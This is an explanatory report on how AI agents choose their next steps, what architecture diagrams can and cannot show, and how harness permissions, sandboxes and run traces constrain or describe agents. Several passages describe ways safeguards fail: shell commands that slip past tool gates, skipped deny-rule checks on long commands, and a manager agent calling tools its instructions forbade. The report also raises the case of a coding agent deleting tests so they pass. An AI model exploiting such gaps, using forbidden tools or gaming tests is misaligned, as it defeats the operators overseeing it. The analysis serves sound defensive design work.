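# Model-decided control flow and what agent architecture diagrams describe

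## What an agent diagram shows and who chooses the next step

As most engineers now use the term, an AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses the next step while the program runs. An LLM is a neural network trained to continue text; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The model may search a database, read the results, search again, send an email or stop. Nobody sets the order of these steps in advance, and it may differ between two runs on the same request.

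Engineers usually explain a system with an architecture diagram, which shows the components as boxes and the connections between them as arrows, and is drawn before or apart from any run. The habit comes from software in which programmers fix the control flow, meaning the order in which steps run, including where they branch, repeat and stop. A reader can trace that order by following the arrows from the first box to the last. In an agent diagram, arrows lead from the box labelled "model" to every tool, and the diagram doesn't show which one the system will follow. People who build and study agents disagree about what such a diagram is still useful for.

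### Workflows and agents

This report takes its working definitions from *Building effective agents*, a guide that Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote for the AI developer Anthropic in December 2024. The guide defines a workflow as a system whose models and tools run along "predefined code paths", and an agent as one whose models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". In a workflow, or fixed pipeline, program code sets the order of model and tool calls, while in an agent the model sets it at run time, usually inside a loop.

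The programmer Simon Willison, in a post also called *Building effective agents*, complained that people who say "agent" tend to assume everyone else shares their definition, and he praised the guide for stating its own. The guide's distinction is still largely in use. *Inference after coding agents* (2026), a paper on coding agents in statistical research, treats it as current usage. Ou (2026), in *What is an AI agent?*, a post for the software company LangChain, defines an agent as a system that uses a language model "to decide the control flow of an application".

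A model "decides" the next step in the sense that it outputs text and code acts according to that text. *What are agents?*, a page in the documentation for Hugging Face's smolagents library, gives a line of code for each degree of control. The line for a router is `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()`, where a programmer wrote both paths and the model's output only determines which one runs. In `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)`, the model's output determines the function and its inputs. In `while llm_should_continue(): execute_next_step()`, it also determines how long the run continues.

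Most real systems mix the two, at least according to the companies that sell the tools. Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building either kind, has a table comparing what happens when the model decides with what happens when the developer does. For example, if the model is in control, a person approves or refuses individual tool calls as they come up, while if the developer is, the process stops to ask a human at points the developer set beforehand. Microsoft says the usual compromise is a workflow for the high-level process with agents inside some of its steps. Ou also places most production systems between the two, but neither Ou nor Microsoft gives a count.

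Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and recorded who decides what happens next in each. In nine, the model selects the tools throughout. In Agentless and AutoCodeRover, code sets the order of the phases and calls the model at set points. In Aider, the user does the navigating and the model has no tools to call. Prometheus is a hybrid. The model chooses tools freely inside each node of a graph, while code moves the system from node to node by testing recorded facts, such as whether an earlier step reproduced the bug. This is less mixing of model and code control than Microsoft and Ou describe. Coding may be a special case, though, because automated tests can check the work, which Anthropic gives as a reason agents do well at it.

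### The loop, step by step

The loop inside most of these agents goes back to *ReAct* (2022), by Yao, Zhao and colleagues. They showed a model a few worked examples in which a person had written out thoughts, actions and observations, and let it continue in the same format on new problems. In pseudocode, without the error handling:

```
context = [instructions, tool descriptions, user's request]
calls = 0
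while calls < max_calls:                  # code
    thought, action = model(context)      # MODEL
    context += [thought, action]          # code
    if action is "finish":                # code tests what the MODEL chose
        return action.answer
    observation = run(action)             # code
    context += [observation]              # code
    calls += 1                            # code
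return "step limit reached"               # code
```

The code passes the whole context to the model, which returns a thought and an action. The thought is free text, such as "I need to find the order first", and the action names a tool and its arguments. The code adds both to the context. If the action is to finish, the run ends with the model's answer. Otherwise the code executes the action, adds the result (the observation) to the context and repeats these steps until the model finishes or the count reaches the limit.

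Only one line calls the model, but the model's response determines which tool to use, what arguments to pass and when to stop. The rest is ordinary code that an engineer can read. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "harness" for everything around the model: the loop, tool definitions, permission checks and context management. The paper examines the source code of eleven coding harnesses and finds this loop in nine. The smallest harness, mini-SWE-agent, is about 100 lines long.

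Yao and colleagues model the choice of action at step *t* as a policy π(*a_t* | *c_t*), which gives each possible action a probability based on the context *c_t*. The context is every observation and action so far, (*o_1*, *a_1*, …, *o_{t−1}*, *a_{t−1}*, *o_t*). The part of this policy that determines which tool or step comes next is the model's routing policy. ReAct expands the set of available actions from *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An action from *L*, called a thought, has no effect outside the program and returns no observation. It is added to the context, so it can affect later steps only as text that the model reads. How much thoughts affect later steps is disputed, and *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's results to the similarity between the worked examples and the test problems.

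One of the worked examples for trivia questions shows how the sequence of actions depends on what each search returns. The available actions are to search Wikipedia for a page, look up a phrase on that page, and finish. The question asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. A search for the orogeny and a lookup of "eastern sector" lead to the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" turns up two regions with that name, so the next search is for "High Plains (United States)", and the run then finishes with 1,800 to 7,000 feet. The run could have been one step shorter if Wikipedia had returned the American region straight away. Another example uses the same loop but needs only a search, a lookup and an answer.

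Present-day systems differ from this mostly in implementation details. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, a structured request with a tool name and arguments, which the harness executes before querying the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the turn ends when the model produces a message instead of another call. Hard limits on the number of steps vary considerably. Yao and colleagues stopped runs at seven steps on one question set and five on another, after finding that more steps did not help. In the comparison by Barbaste and colleagues, Google's Gemini CLI stops by default after 100 turns, while the Pi harness deliberately has no cap.

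### A refund agent, drawn twice

Suppose an online shop wants to automate refund requests, and gives its system four tools: look up the order, check the refund policy, issue the refund, email the customer. Anthropic's guide has work of this sort on both sides of its line. Refund requests appear there as an example of routing, a workflow pattern that sends each type of query down its own path, and again under customer support, which the guide considers a natural fit for agents. The shop could build either of these:

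```
PIPELINE
request -> look up order -> check policy -> refund allowed?
    yes -> issue refund -> email customer -> end
    no  -> email customer -> end

LOOP
request -> model
model -> look up order | check policy | issue refund | email customer
each tool -> model
model -> end
```

A run's route is the ordered sequence of tools and steps in that run. The pipeline has two routes, and the diagram shows both.

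For the loop, suppose that the harness allows at most six tool calls, runs them one at a time and refuses none. Before each call the model can pick any of the four tools, so there are 4 routes with one call, 4 × 4 = 16 with two, and 4^*k* with *k*. The model may also answer without calling anything, which adds one more. The total is

4^0 + 4^1 + 4^2 + 4^3 + 4^4 + 4^5 + 4^6 = 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 + 4,096 = 5,461,

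and one small drawing covers them all. The count leaves out the arguments, such as which order and how much money, so the number of distinct runs is far larger.

Many of these are routes no shop would want. Of the total, 127 use neither the policy check nor the refund tool. In the other 5,334, one of those two tools comes first, and by symmetry it is the refund tool in half the cases. So 2,667 routes issue a refund before any policy check. This is a count of possible routes and doesn't measure how often a model takes them. A good model with clear instructions might look up the order, check the policy and only then issue the refund in nearly every run. But that expectation depends on the model's training and the wording of the instructions, neither of which is in the diagram.

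### Parts, possible transitions and actual transitions

An engineer who draws a diagram may be claiming that certain parts exist, that certain transitions can happen (an email may follow a refund), or that certain transitions will happen (the refund will follow the policy check). When code fixes the order of the steps, readers seldom have reason to separate these claims, because a correct drawing of a pipeline supports all three.

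Once a reader of the workflow drawing knows the outcome of the policy check, they can work out every remaining step, barring a crash. This is true even if a language model does the checking, because its output can only select one of two paths that a programmer wrote. The loop drawing shows only the system's parts and the possible transitions between them, and in some systems even the list of parts can change. Codex, for example, can use tools from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol, and Bolin points out that those servers can change their list of tools in the middle of a conversation.

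In *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, a survey of methods for optimizing such systems, Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish a reusable template, the realized graph that a particular run uses, and the execution trace, which records that run's states, actions, observations and costs. They still count a branch that a programmer wrote in advance, such as one retry after a failed retrieval, as fixed structure. They write the template as a tuple (*V*, *E*, Φ, Σ, *A*), where *V* and *E* are the nodes and edges, Φ holds each node's settings (its prompt, tools and choice of model), Σ is the scheduling or routing policy, and *A* is the set of permitted activations and edits.

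A box-and-arrow drawing shows *V* and *E*. That is nearly enough to describe the refund pipeline, because its Σ is one yes-or-no condition that the engineer can write beside the arrow. In the refund loop, most of Σ is inside the model, so the drawing doesn't show it.

A reader can't always tell from a diagram's shape which kind of system it depicts. Anthropic's guide describes parallelization, in which code splits a task into set pieces and several model calls work on them at once, and orchestrator-workers, in which a central model splits up the task and hands the pieces to other models. Anthropic calls the two "topographically similar", but in orchestrator-workers the central model works out the subtasks from the input. The guide still classes that pattern as a workflow, even though a model decides much of the control flow at run time. According to Hugging Face's blog post *Workflow vs.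 Agent*, several "agents" with different roles may be following a fixed procedure whose branches a programmer could list beforehand, while a system that displays a tidy graph of steps may be inserting and reordering them as it runs.

The same diagram can also describe very different agents. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) compares the coding agents Codex CLI and OpenCode with a much smaller research prototype named Ark. All three run a ReAct loop, written as a `while` loop, in which the model picks the tool at each pass. A diagram of that control architecture would fit all three, but a reader couldn't use it to predict which file each agent will open first.

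### Why two runs differ

The best-known reason an agent can take different steps on identical input is chance. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the refund agent's model puts 90% on the policy check and 10% on the refund tool at some point, about one run in ten will choose the refund tool there. Developers can make the software always pick the most likely token, but that removes only this source of variation.

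The wording of the input also affects which steps the model chooses. For a text game about household chores, Yao and colleagues turned off random sampling and tested six versions of the prompt, each containing a different ordered pair of the same three worked examples. The success rate was 48% with the worst version and 71% with the best. The model, tools and loop were the same throughout, and only actions in the game can win it, so the model's actions must have differed between versions. In the refund agent, the customer writes part of the prompt. The order of the tool list is also part of the input, and Bolin describes an early bug that made Codex list its outside tools in an inconsistent order. He mentions the bug because it increased computing time and doesn't report any effect on the model's choices.

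The next step also depends on what the tools return. One trivia question in the ReAct tests asked about the size of a hotel that had grown since the dataset's answer was recorded. The model found the newer figure on the web, so its answer didn't match the dataset's. When Yao and colleagues reviewed a sample of wrong answers by hand, they attributed 23% of them to searches that returned empty or unhelpful results. In the refund agent's case, the order database might time out, and the model might then try again, apologize to the customer, or continue without the order.

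Finally, somebody may replace the model. When Yao and colleagues ran the household game with GPT-3 instead of Google's PaLM-540B, success rose from 70.9% to 78.4%. Barbaste and colleagues found that the default models behind Gemini CLI advanced by a full generation between their April and July 2026 snapshots. They observe that the routing layer exists to absorb such changes so that the loop doesn't have to. Codex keeps separate instructions for each generation of model and now fetches them from a server at run time, so a new model can come with a new prompt. A diagram of the loop would stay the same in both cases.

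Programmers have long left the next step open until run time. A web server picks a function according to the address in each request. A program with buttons waits for clicks, and nobody expects its architecture diagram to show their order. The loop drawing is just as ordinary. It shows the possible steps, and events determine their order.

A web server differs from an agent in what chooses the next step. The server's rule for picking a function is a table or a few lines of code. An engineer can read it, work out before any run which requests will reach the refund function, and trust the answer until somebody edits the rule. Nobody can read the corresponding rule in a language model this way, because training produced it as numerical weights (540 billion of them in PaLM-540B). Its input is the entire context, including the customer's exact phrasing, and engineers find out what it does mostly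 by running it. The buttons are also a poor comparison because the person who clicks them is outside the system, whereas the model is one of the boxes in the diagram, and the shop pays the refund whichever of the 5,461 routes led to it.

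## The view that the diagram states limits, and the limits hold

One defense of architecture diagrams is that they state limits on what an agent can do rather than predict its route. A shop that can't predict which of the 5,461 routes its refund agent will take can still make some of them impossible. On this view, a diagram of the harness shows which tools the model can reach and which checks lie between the model and each tool. Ordinary code runs those checks on every call, so a reader who knows them can work out what no run will do, even without knowing what the model tends to choose. In the notation from Yue and colleagues' survey, the reader relies on *A*, the set of permitted activations, rather than Σ, the routing policy.

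Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a good system to test this view on because there is a detailed account of its checks. Liu, Zhao and colleagues traced the architecture of version 2.1.88 through about 512,000 lines of source code in *Dive into Claude Code* (2026). They worked from code extracted from a public software package because Anthropic publishes user documentation but no detailed description of the architecture.

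### One tool call through Claude Code

The running example in the paper is a request to fix a failing test in a file called `auth.test.ts`. Suppose the model wants to run the tests to see the failure. The command passes through these stages:

1. Before calling the model, the harness assembles the list of available tools and drops any that a blanket deny rule covers. The model never sees those tools.
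2. The model returns a tool call for the shell with the command `npm test`, and the harness parses it.
3. The harness runs any hooks, which are scripts that a user or administrator has registered for this point in the loop. A hook can refuse the call, demand a person's approval or rewrite the arguments.
4. The harness compares the call with its permission rules. Deny rules take precedence over all others, so a rule against all shell commands defeats a narrower rule that allows `npm test`. If no rule matches, the default is to ask the user.
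5. The harness runs the command, inside a sandbox if someone has switched one on. A sandbox is a restriction, here on files and network access, that applies to a program whatever the program tries to do.
6. The harness adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again.

The model can open a file or contact a server only through a tool call. Liu and colleagues point out that this matters for security, because the checks run in separate code and even a model that an attacker has manipulated can't override them.

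A refusal doesn't usually end the run. The model receives the reason and can try something else on the next pass, so the limits influence the route but don't determine it.

Users can write standing instructions for Claude Code in a file named CLAUDE.md, which the harness passes to the model as part of the conversation. Liu and colleagues call the model's compliance with these instructions "probabilistic" and contrast it with the deterministic permission rules. A shop's instruction to "always check the policy before refunding" may well make the 2,667 refund-first routes rarer, but it doesn't remove any of them.

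### Few planned steps and many checks

Liu and colleagues identify "minimal scaffolding, maximal operational harness" as one of Claude Code's design principles. Scaffolding means code that makes some decisions for the model, such as a planner that breaks a task into steps or a state graph that specifies which step may follow which. Claude Code has neither in its core loop. Its engineers focused on permissions, context management and error recovery, and left the model what the paper calls "full latitude over which tools to invoke and in what order". The reasoning is that as models improve, they benefit more from this kind of support than from a framework that narrows their choices.

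The paper doesn't test this rationale. There is weak support for it from mini-SWE-agent, the harness of about 100 lines, whose published benchmark scores are in the same range as those of far larger systems. But Barbaste and colleagues, who make the comparison, warn that developers reported these scores themselves and used different models.

Liu and colleagues write that about 1.6% of Claude Code's codebase is "AI decision logic" and the other 98.4% is infrastructure, which seems to quantify the principle. They attribute the estimate to community analysis when they introduce it, but later repeat it without the attribution, and they don't explain how anyone sorted the lines into the two groups. If the estimate is right, the decision logic is roughly 8,200 lines.

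The 1.6% is a share of the code and doesn't measure how many of the decisions the model makes. As in the ReAct loop, one line of code can let the model choose every tool, and the weights behind those choices aren't in the codebase. If Anthropic doubled the code for its terminal display, the 1.6% would fall, but the model would choose as many steps as before.

The 98.4% figure also doesn't measure how tightly the harness limits the model, because much of a harness limits nothing. Barbaste and colleagues found that roughly three-fifths of OpenCode's source code, excluding tests, is user interfaces and other client software. The 98.4% figure is some evidence of where engineers spend their effort, but the case for the limits view doesn't depend on it.

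### Two comparisons of source code

Claude Code is one product, and its design could be unusual. The source-code studies by Rombaut and by Barbaste and colleagues cover many more.

Rombaut chose the 13 agents from 22 candidates, requiring that each be built for coding, have readable source code and differ from the others in architecture. Claude Code did not qualify because Anthropic distributes it as a compiled program. The study compares one fixed version of each agent along 12 dimensions, which cover control, tools and environment, and the management of resources such as context and memory. Rombaut, the sole author, used language models to help navigate the code and checked the resulting observations against the source.

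Seven of the 13 systems use a plain ReAct loop as their primary structure, but 11 combine several types of loop, for example by adding a cycle that runs the tests and repairs what failed, or by making several complete attempts and picking the best. In Moatless Tools, a configuration setting determines whether the same agent code runs in a simple loop or inside a tree search that explores many alternative sequences of actions. A drawing labelled "ReAct loop" would leave out a good deal about most of these systems. The omission matters more to someone who wants to predict the route than to someone who wants to know its limits. A retry loop makes the route longer, but a harness that checks every tool call also checks the calls in the retry.

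Barbaste and colleagues studied eleven harnesses, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral. They used releases from July 2026, except for Claude Code, where the newest source available to them dated from March. They searched every dependency list and source file, about four million lines in all, for general-purpose agent frameworks such as LangChain, LangGraph and AutoGen. None of the eleven uses one to run its agent. OpenCode comes closest, using an outside library to communicate with models but not to organize the agent's steps.

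This matters for diagrams because a developer using a framework such as LangGraph writes out the graph of steps, which anyone can then draw from the code. Most of these harnesses have no such graph, so a diagram of them can show only the parts, the possible calls and the checks. But the finding doesn't rule out fixed sequences, since programmers can fix an order of steps by hand without any framework, and one agent in Rombaut's sample, Prometheus, does run on LangGraph.

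The two accounts of Claude Code seem to conflict over what decides the order of work, mostly because one of them describes an optional mode. Liu and colleagues present Claude Code as a system that leaves the order to the model. Barbaste and colleagues call it "compositional-prescriptive", because a lead agent directs its workers through research, synthesis, implementation and verification, and each worker may use only 16 tools. They contrast this with Codex, which originally let the model organize the work and relied on the operating system for safety. The four phases belong to Claude Code's optional coordinator mode, which an environment variable or a feature flag turns on.

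Codex has meanwhile become more prescriptive, with a planning mode and predefined roles for subagents. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that the remaining difference between the two products is where they guarantee safety, with Codex doing so in the operating system and Claude Code through layers of review. This is a difference in limits, which an engineer could show in a diagram.

### A guarantee for every route

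The refund agent shows what a limit can achieve. The simplest one is to remove the refund tool. With three tools left and at most six calls, the number of routes falls to

3^0 + 3^1 + 3^2 + 3^3 + 3^4 + 3^5 + 3^6 = 1,093,

and none of them contains a refund. A blanket deny rule in Claude Code has this effect, since the harness removes the tool before the model sees the list.

But the shop wanted to automate refunds. A better limit keeps the tool and refuses any refund that the policy check hasn't approved. In Claude Code this could be a hook. In pseudocode:

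```
def permitted(call, log):              # code, runs before every tool call
    if call.tool != "issue refund":
        return True
    for entry in log:                  # calls the harness has already executed
        if (entry.tool == "check policy"
                and entry.order == call.order
                and entry.result == "allowed"):
            return True
    return False
```

The claim is that in every run, each refund comes after an approval for the same order. This is true of an empty log. Suppose it is true of the log after some number of calls. If the next call is not a refund, the claim is still true. If it is a refund, the harness executes it only after finding an approval for that order in the log, so the claim is still true. By induction, it holds for runs of any length.

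The argument makes no assumption about the model. It works for a good model, a bad one, one that a customer has tricked, and whichever one the shop buys next year. The 2,667 routes that issue a refund before any policy check can no longer happen, which leaves at most 2,794. The engineer can add the rule to the drawing:

```
request -> model
model -> look up order | check policy | email customer
model -> GATE -> issue refund     (only if "check policy" allowed this order)
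each tool or refusal -> model
model -> end
```

Readers of this version can make a firm statement about refunds, which they couldn't do from the original loop drawing, but they still can't tell what the agent will do next.

The guarantee covers only what someone thought to write into the rule. The rule would let the model refund $500 on a $50 order, because it doesn't limit the amount. It would also let the model refund the same order twice. Both gaps are easy to close once someone notices them.

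Rules of this kind are also much better at preventing actions than at causing them. The shop wants every customer to receive an email, but the gate can't make that happen. The harness could refuse to let a run end before the email goes out. Hermes, an open-source harness from Nous Research, has a similar guard. According to Barbaste and colleagues, if the model changes code and tries to finish without fresh evidence that the change works, the harness makes it continue. But with a guard like this, the shop's model would still have to choose the email tool, and if it never did, the run would eventually reach its step limit without sending the email.

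### A shell in the tools box

Suppose the shop now adds a fifth tool, a shell, so that the agent can unzip customers' photographs of damaged goods. A shell runs any command the model writes. If the key to the shop's payment account is on the same machine, the model can write a command that contacts the payment company and moves the money directly. The gate lets the call through because the tool is named "shell", not "issue refund". The induction is still valid for the "issue refund" tool, but it no longer covers every refund.

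Coding agents face this problem constantly because most of their usefulness comes from running commands. Rombaut sorts their tools into four core capabilities (reading, searching, editing and executing), and mini-SWE-agent gets all four from a single shell tool. Its diagram would have one box for tools. With a cap of six calls, the diagram would have seven routes, from no calls to six, but the agent could do a practically unlimited number of different things on those routes.

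Harness developers try to recover the limits by inspecting the command. Claude Code can apply rules to a command's text as well as to the tool's name. OpenCode parses each command, so always allowing `git commit` doesn't also allow every other git command. Hermes undoes tricks such as breaking up a word with quotation marks, then compares the command with 47 dangerous patterns.

These measures help, but a command's text doesn't determine what it does. `npm test` runs whatever script the project's settings file names, and a coding agent can usually edit that file. A user who allows both edits and `npm test` has therefore allowed the agent to run nearly anything.

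Inspection also takes time, and developers sometimes cut it short. Liu and colleagues cite security researchers who found that when a command had more than 50 parts, Claude Code stopped checking each part against the deny rules and instead showed the user one general request for approval. Checking each part had been freezing the interface. The diagram of the permission system would not show this difference in how long commands are handled.

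### Subagents that nobody drew

Many agents can also start other agents. The refund model might hand a complicated complaint to a subagent, which runs its own loop and reports back. The number of loops depends on the run, so a diagram drawn beforehand can't show them all. Barbaste and colleagues found some form of subagent in nine of the eleven harnesses.

For the limits view, the number of subagents matters less than whether the same limits apply to them. Whether they do depends on the product. The table combines details from Liu and colleagues and Barbaste and colleagues.

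| Harness | Operating-system sandbox | Limits on a subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Built in on Linux, macOS and Windows | Inherits the parent's sandbox and command policy |
| Claude Code | Optional | Usually inherits the session's permission rules; its definition can set a different permission mode, unless the parent is in one of three modes that take precedence |
| OpenCode | None | Inherits what the parent may not do |
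| Hermes | None on the local machine; can run commands in containers or on remote machines | Gets no tool that the parent lacks, and six tools are always off limits |
| Pi | None built in | Runs as a separate process with the tools its definition lists; no limit on depth |

In a diagram of Codex, an engineer can draw one agent and reasonably claim that the limits on it also cover its descendants. The same claim about Pi would need a separate argument, because Pi's subagents come from an optional extension and the harness doesn't track how deeply they nest.

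Inherited rules can still fail when they depend on history. The refund gate searches a log for an approval. If each subagent keeps its own log, one that starts after the parent has checked the policy will find no approval and refuse a legitimate refund. If all of them share a log and the shop has added a rule against refunding twice, two subagents working at the same moment might both find no earlier refund and both pay. Programmers can prevent this with locks, but the simple induction relied on calls happening one at a time, and a diagram with a single loop can lead readers to assume the same.

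### Moving the limit to the sandbox

Defenders of the view can reply that the limit was in the wrong place. If a shell can do anything, engineers should restrict what any command can reach instead of judging commands one by one. Codex does this on Linux by running commands in a sandbox where most of the file system is read-only and the network can be switched off. Certain folders, including the one that holds a project's version history, stay read-only even when the model may write to everything around them. The operating system applies these restrictions to the running program, so it makes no difference how the model phrases a command.

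For the shop, this means keeping the payment key out of the shell's reach and blocking the shell's access to the payment company. A separate refund service holds the key, checks for an approval and blocks duplicate refunds. The model or a subagent can then write any command, but can issue a refund only through the service. This restores the guarantee about refunds, provided the sandbox itself is secure.

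I think this reply saves the central claim that code can put firm limits on an agent whose route nobody can predict. But accepting it means giving up several things that made the original view attractive.

This view assumes, among other things, that readers can find the limits in the diagram. The limits now depend on which process holds a key, which folders are writable and whether anyone switched the sandbox on, and few architecture diagrams show any of that. Claude Code has the same loop and the same tools with or without its sandbox. Five of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied have no built-in sandbox. Pi's developers deliberately leave it out because, they say, a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Even experts can find such facts hard to establish. Rombaut lists Gemini CLI as running commands without isolation, while Barbaste and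 colleagues, looking at a later version, describe sandboxing on three operating systems.

The diagrams also leave out timing. Liu and colleagues discuss two vulnerabilities, since fixed, in which code from a project's own configuration could run before Claude Code had asked the user whether to trust the project. All the checks existed but weren't active yet. They acknowledge that their own diagram of the permission system shows the order of the checks but not when each one takes effect.

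A sandbox is also less precise than the refund gate. It can block a folder or a server, but it can't apply rules about refunds, policies or order numbers. The shop could enforce its precise rule again only by building a service with refund logic. A coding agent has no equivalent service to stop it from deleting tests to make them pass. It needs write access to the test files to do its job, so a sandbox that allows legitimate edits also allows it to delete the tests.

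Finally, some limits are not deterministic, even when deterministic code applies them. In many cases the harness reliably stops and asks, but a person or another model decides the answer. Liu and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which users approved about 93% of the requests they saw. Some of those approvals were surely sensible, but Liu and colleagues take the figure as a sign that people stop reading. Claude Code can instead send the question to a language-model classifier. Codex has a similar reviewer, and Rombaut found that Codex also gives the main model a tool for requesting wider sandbox access during a session. A box labelled "permissions" might therefore contain a fixed rule, an inattentive user or a second model, and only the fixed rule supports a proof like the one for the refund gate.

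## The view that records of runs describe the system

The refund gate guarantees that no refund comes before an approval, but it doesn't show how the shop's agent usually handles a request. The shop could learn that from what the agent has already done. Harrison Chase's *In software, the code documents the app. In AI, the traces do* (2026) argues that engineers should treat records of runs as an agent's main documentation. Chase heads LangChain, and the post ends with an advertisement for LangSmith, the company's product for storing and inspecting such records.

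Each record is a trace of one run, including any reasoning the model wrote. Chase begins with ordinary software, where a programmer can find out what happens when a user submits a form by reading the function that handles it. His sample agent has no such function. Its code names a model, three tools and a short instruction, then starts the run. The model decides which tool to call and when to stop, so he concludes that the "source of truth" about the application has moved from the code to the traces. He gives the example of an agent that repeats a failed call five times with the same arguments. The retry code works as intended, but the model responds wrongly to the error message, and an engineer can see this only in the trace.

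Chase has an interest in this conclusion, but Rombaut's reading of source code supports his premise. His conclusion is stronger than that premise supports. The function that handles a form covers every form anyone will ever submit, but an engineer who has read one refund trace knows how that customer's case went and little about the next one. Chase also calls the code "just scaffolding", which overlooks the checks in the harness. A trace shows a check only if the run triggers it.

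Even Chase's debugging method requires more than records. He recommends loading the saved state from just before a bad decision into a test environment, changing the prompt and running the model again. This is an experiment on the model, and the trace supplies only the starting point. He also says that traces show why an agent acted, but that claim depends on whether a model's written reasons can be trusted.

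The view is more defensible when it is about many traces at once. A few hundred traces might show what the system tends to do, rather than just what happened in one run, if someone can combine them into a form that people can read.

### A graph from five refund runs

Process mining is a field that reconstructs business processes from the records they leave behind, and several groups have now applied its methods to agents. The first step is to turn the traces into an event log, a table with one row per event that gives the run, the time and the activity. Suppose the refund agent, without the gate, has handled five requests:

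```
run 1    look up, check, refund, email
run 2    look up, check, refund, email
run 3    look up, check, email
run 4    check, look up, refund, email
run 5    look up, look up, check, refund, email
```

In run 3 the policy ruled out a refund, and in run 5 the order database timed out and the model tried again.

The next step is to count how often each activity comes immediately after each other one. The result is a directly-follows graph. As *Revisiting the Alpha Algorithm To Enable Real-Life Process Discovery Applications* (2023) defines it, the graph has a node for each activity and a weighted arrow for each observed succession, plus artificial markers for the start and end of every run. The five runs give these counts:

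| From | look up | check | refund | email | end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| look up | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| check | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| refund | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| email | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Each of the ten non-zero cells becomes an arrow in the graph. A row with more than one non-zero cell is a branch point, so this agent has three: the start, the lookup and the policy check. The loop drawing had an arrow from the model to every tool and no numbers. This graph shows that the agent usually looks up the order first, usually checks the policy next, and always emails the customer last.

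It can also mislead. A reader can follow the arrows from start to lookup to refund to email to end, which gives a refund with no policy check, but no run took that route. In all four runs with a refund, the check came earlier, but in run 4 it came before the lookup, and the counts cover only pairs of consecutive steps. Someone who treated the counts as probabilities would expect this fault in 16% of runs (4/5 × 1/5), because four runs in five start with a lookup and, leaving out repeats, one lookup in five leads straight to a refund.

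The table is also not enough to determine whether the lookup and the check are independent. Some mining algorithms would draw them as parallel steps because both orders occur. *Resolution limits for process comparison from event data* (2026) proves that nothing computed from the table can establish independence, so that conclusion comes from the algorithm's own rule.

One remedy is to record which step used which result instead of which step came next. In *TraceCompiler*, El Yadouni and Li (2026) link two tool calls only if the second uses a value that could only have come from the first. In a test on travel-booking dialogues with 15,775 known dependencies, 92.8% of the links this rule proposed were real, and it found 94.3% of the real ones. Its F1 score, which combines those two measures, was about 0.94, compared with 0.71 for linking adjacent calls.

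*AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) builds graphs of this kind from raw logs and merges several runs into one graph. In a physics task, the graph shows several constants feeding one intermediate value, which two later calculations use. In the chronological log, these related calls were scattered among others. It is still unclear how accurate the links are. Wu and colleagues have marked 234 dependencies by hand in ten traces, and their full evaluation is under way.

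### A manager with instructions to delegate

A calculator is the clearest small case of an agent system departing from its declared structure. Fournier, Limonad and David built it at IBM Research and describe it in *Agentic AI Process Observability* (2025). They used CrewAI, a framework in which developers describe each agent's role in plain English. A decomposer broke up expressions that contained parentheses, a calculator did arithmetic with math tools, and a project manager assigned the work. All three ran on the same Llama model. Under its instructions, the manager was "not allowed to call tools only to delegate work to other agents".

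They ran the system 290 times on a single input, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4/5, which uses each basic operation once. In the event log, they named each activity after both the agent and the tool, so an addition by the calculator and an addition by the manager counted as different steps. They drew two graphs. The first shows the order and frequency of steps, much like the refund graph. The second comes from causal discovery, a family of methods for inferring which events depend on which, here from their timing. This graph also marks the points where runs split.

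The first graph contained calls to the tool for evaluating parentheses, although the input has none. The logs showed that the model sometimes put parentheses around parts of the expression for no apparent reason. The second graph showed that the manager called the math tools itself in most runs, which was a more serious problem.

```
DECLARED
manager -> decomposer | calculator
calculator -> math tools

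ALSO OBSERVED, IN MOST RUNS
manager -> math tools
```

An architecture diagram drawn from the specification would have shown only the first part, and a reader would have had no reason to doubt it.

Developers want some splits. Fournier and colleagues call a split a decision point if the specification asks for it and a variation point if it arises only because the model behaves inconsistently. To tell them apart, they asked a language model to find an instruction in the specification that matched the split. At one split, the calculator did the division, and then either the calculator or the manager did the addition. The language model matched this to an instruction that division comes before addition, and so treated the split as intended. Fournier and colleagues point out that this instruction concerns the order of the operations, not which agent carries them out. A developer who relied on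 the language model's answer would have missed the problem.

Their proposed repair was to give the manager an explicitly empty list of tools, but the manager still called some. In this setup, the empty list evidently didn't work like the blanket deny rule in Claude Code, though it looks like one. The published code lists the math tools beside the setting that names the manager, which may be how the manager got access to them. The next repair rewrote the task description and the manager's backstory to forbid tool use more strictly, after which only the calculator called tools. Those instructions are no more binding than a CLAUDE.md file. The paper gives no number of runs for the repaired versions, so it is hard to say how rare the manager's calls became.

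This is a toy system with one model and one input, and Fournier and colleagues say the method still needs testing on real applications. But the example shows that a developer can write down a structure, run the system, get answers and not notice that the system isn't using it.

David, Mulian and colleagues (2026), from the same group, have since tried to automate the repair in *Semantic Feature Analysis*. They compare what the model wrote at the same step in different runs, use a decision tree to find the differences that best separate good runs from bad, and have a language model turn those differences into additions to the prompt. In a small example, they told an access-control agent to "reject users that are unauthorized and untrusted" and asked it about an authorized but untrusted user. In 58 of 98 valid runs, the model read "and" as requiring both faults, and in 37 it refused the user.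 The ambiguity was in the wording of the instruction, so neither a diagram nor the control flow would have shown it. The additions to the prompt raised accuracy from 50% to 87% with one model and to 99% with another.

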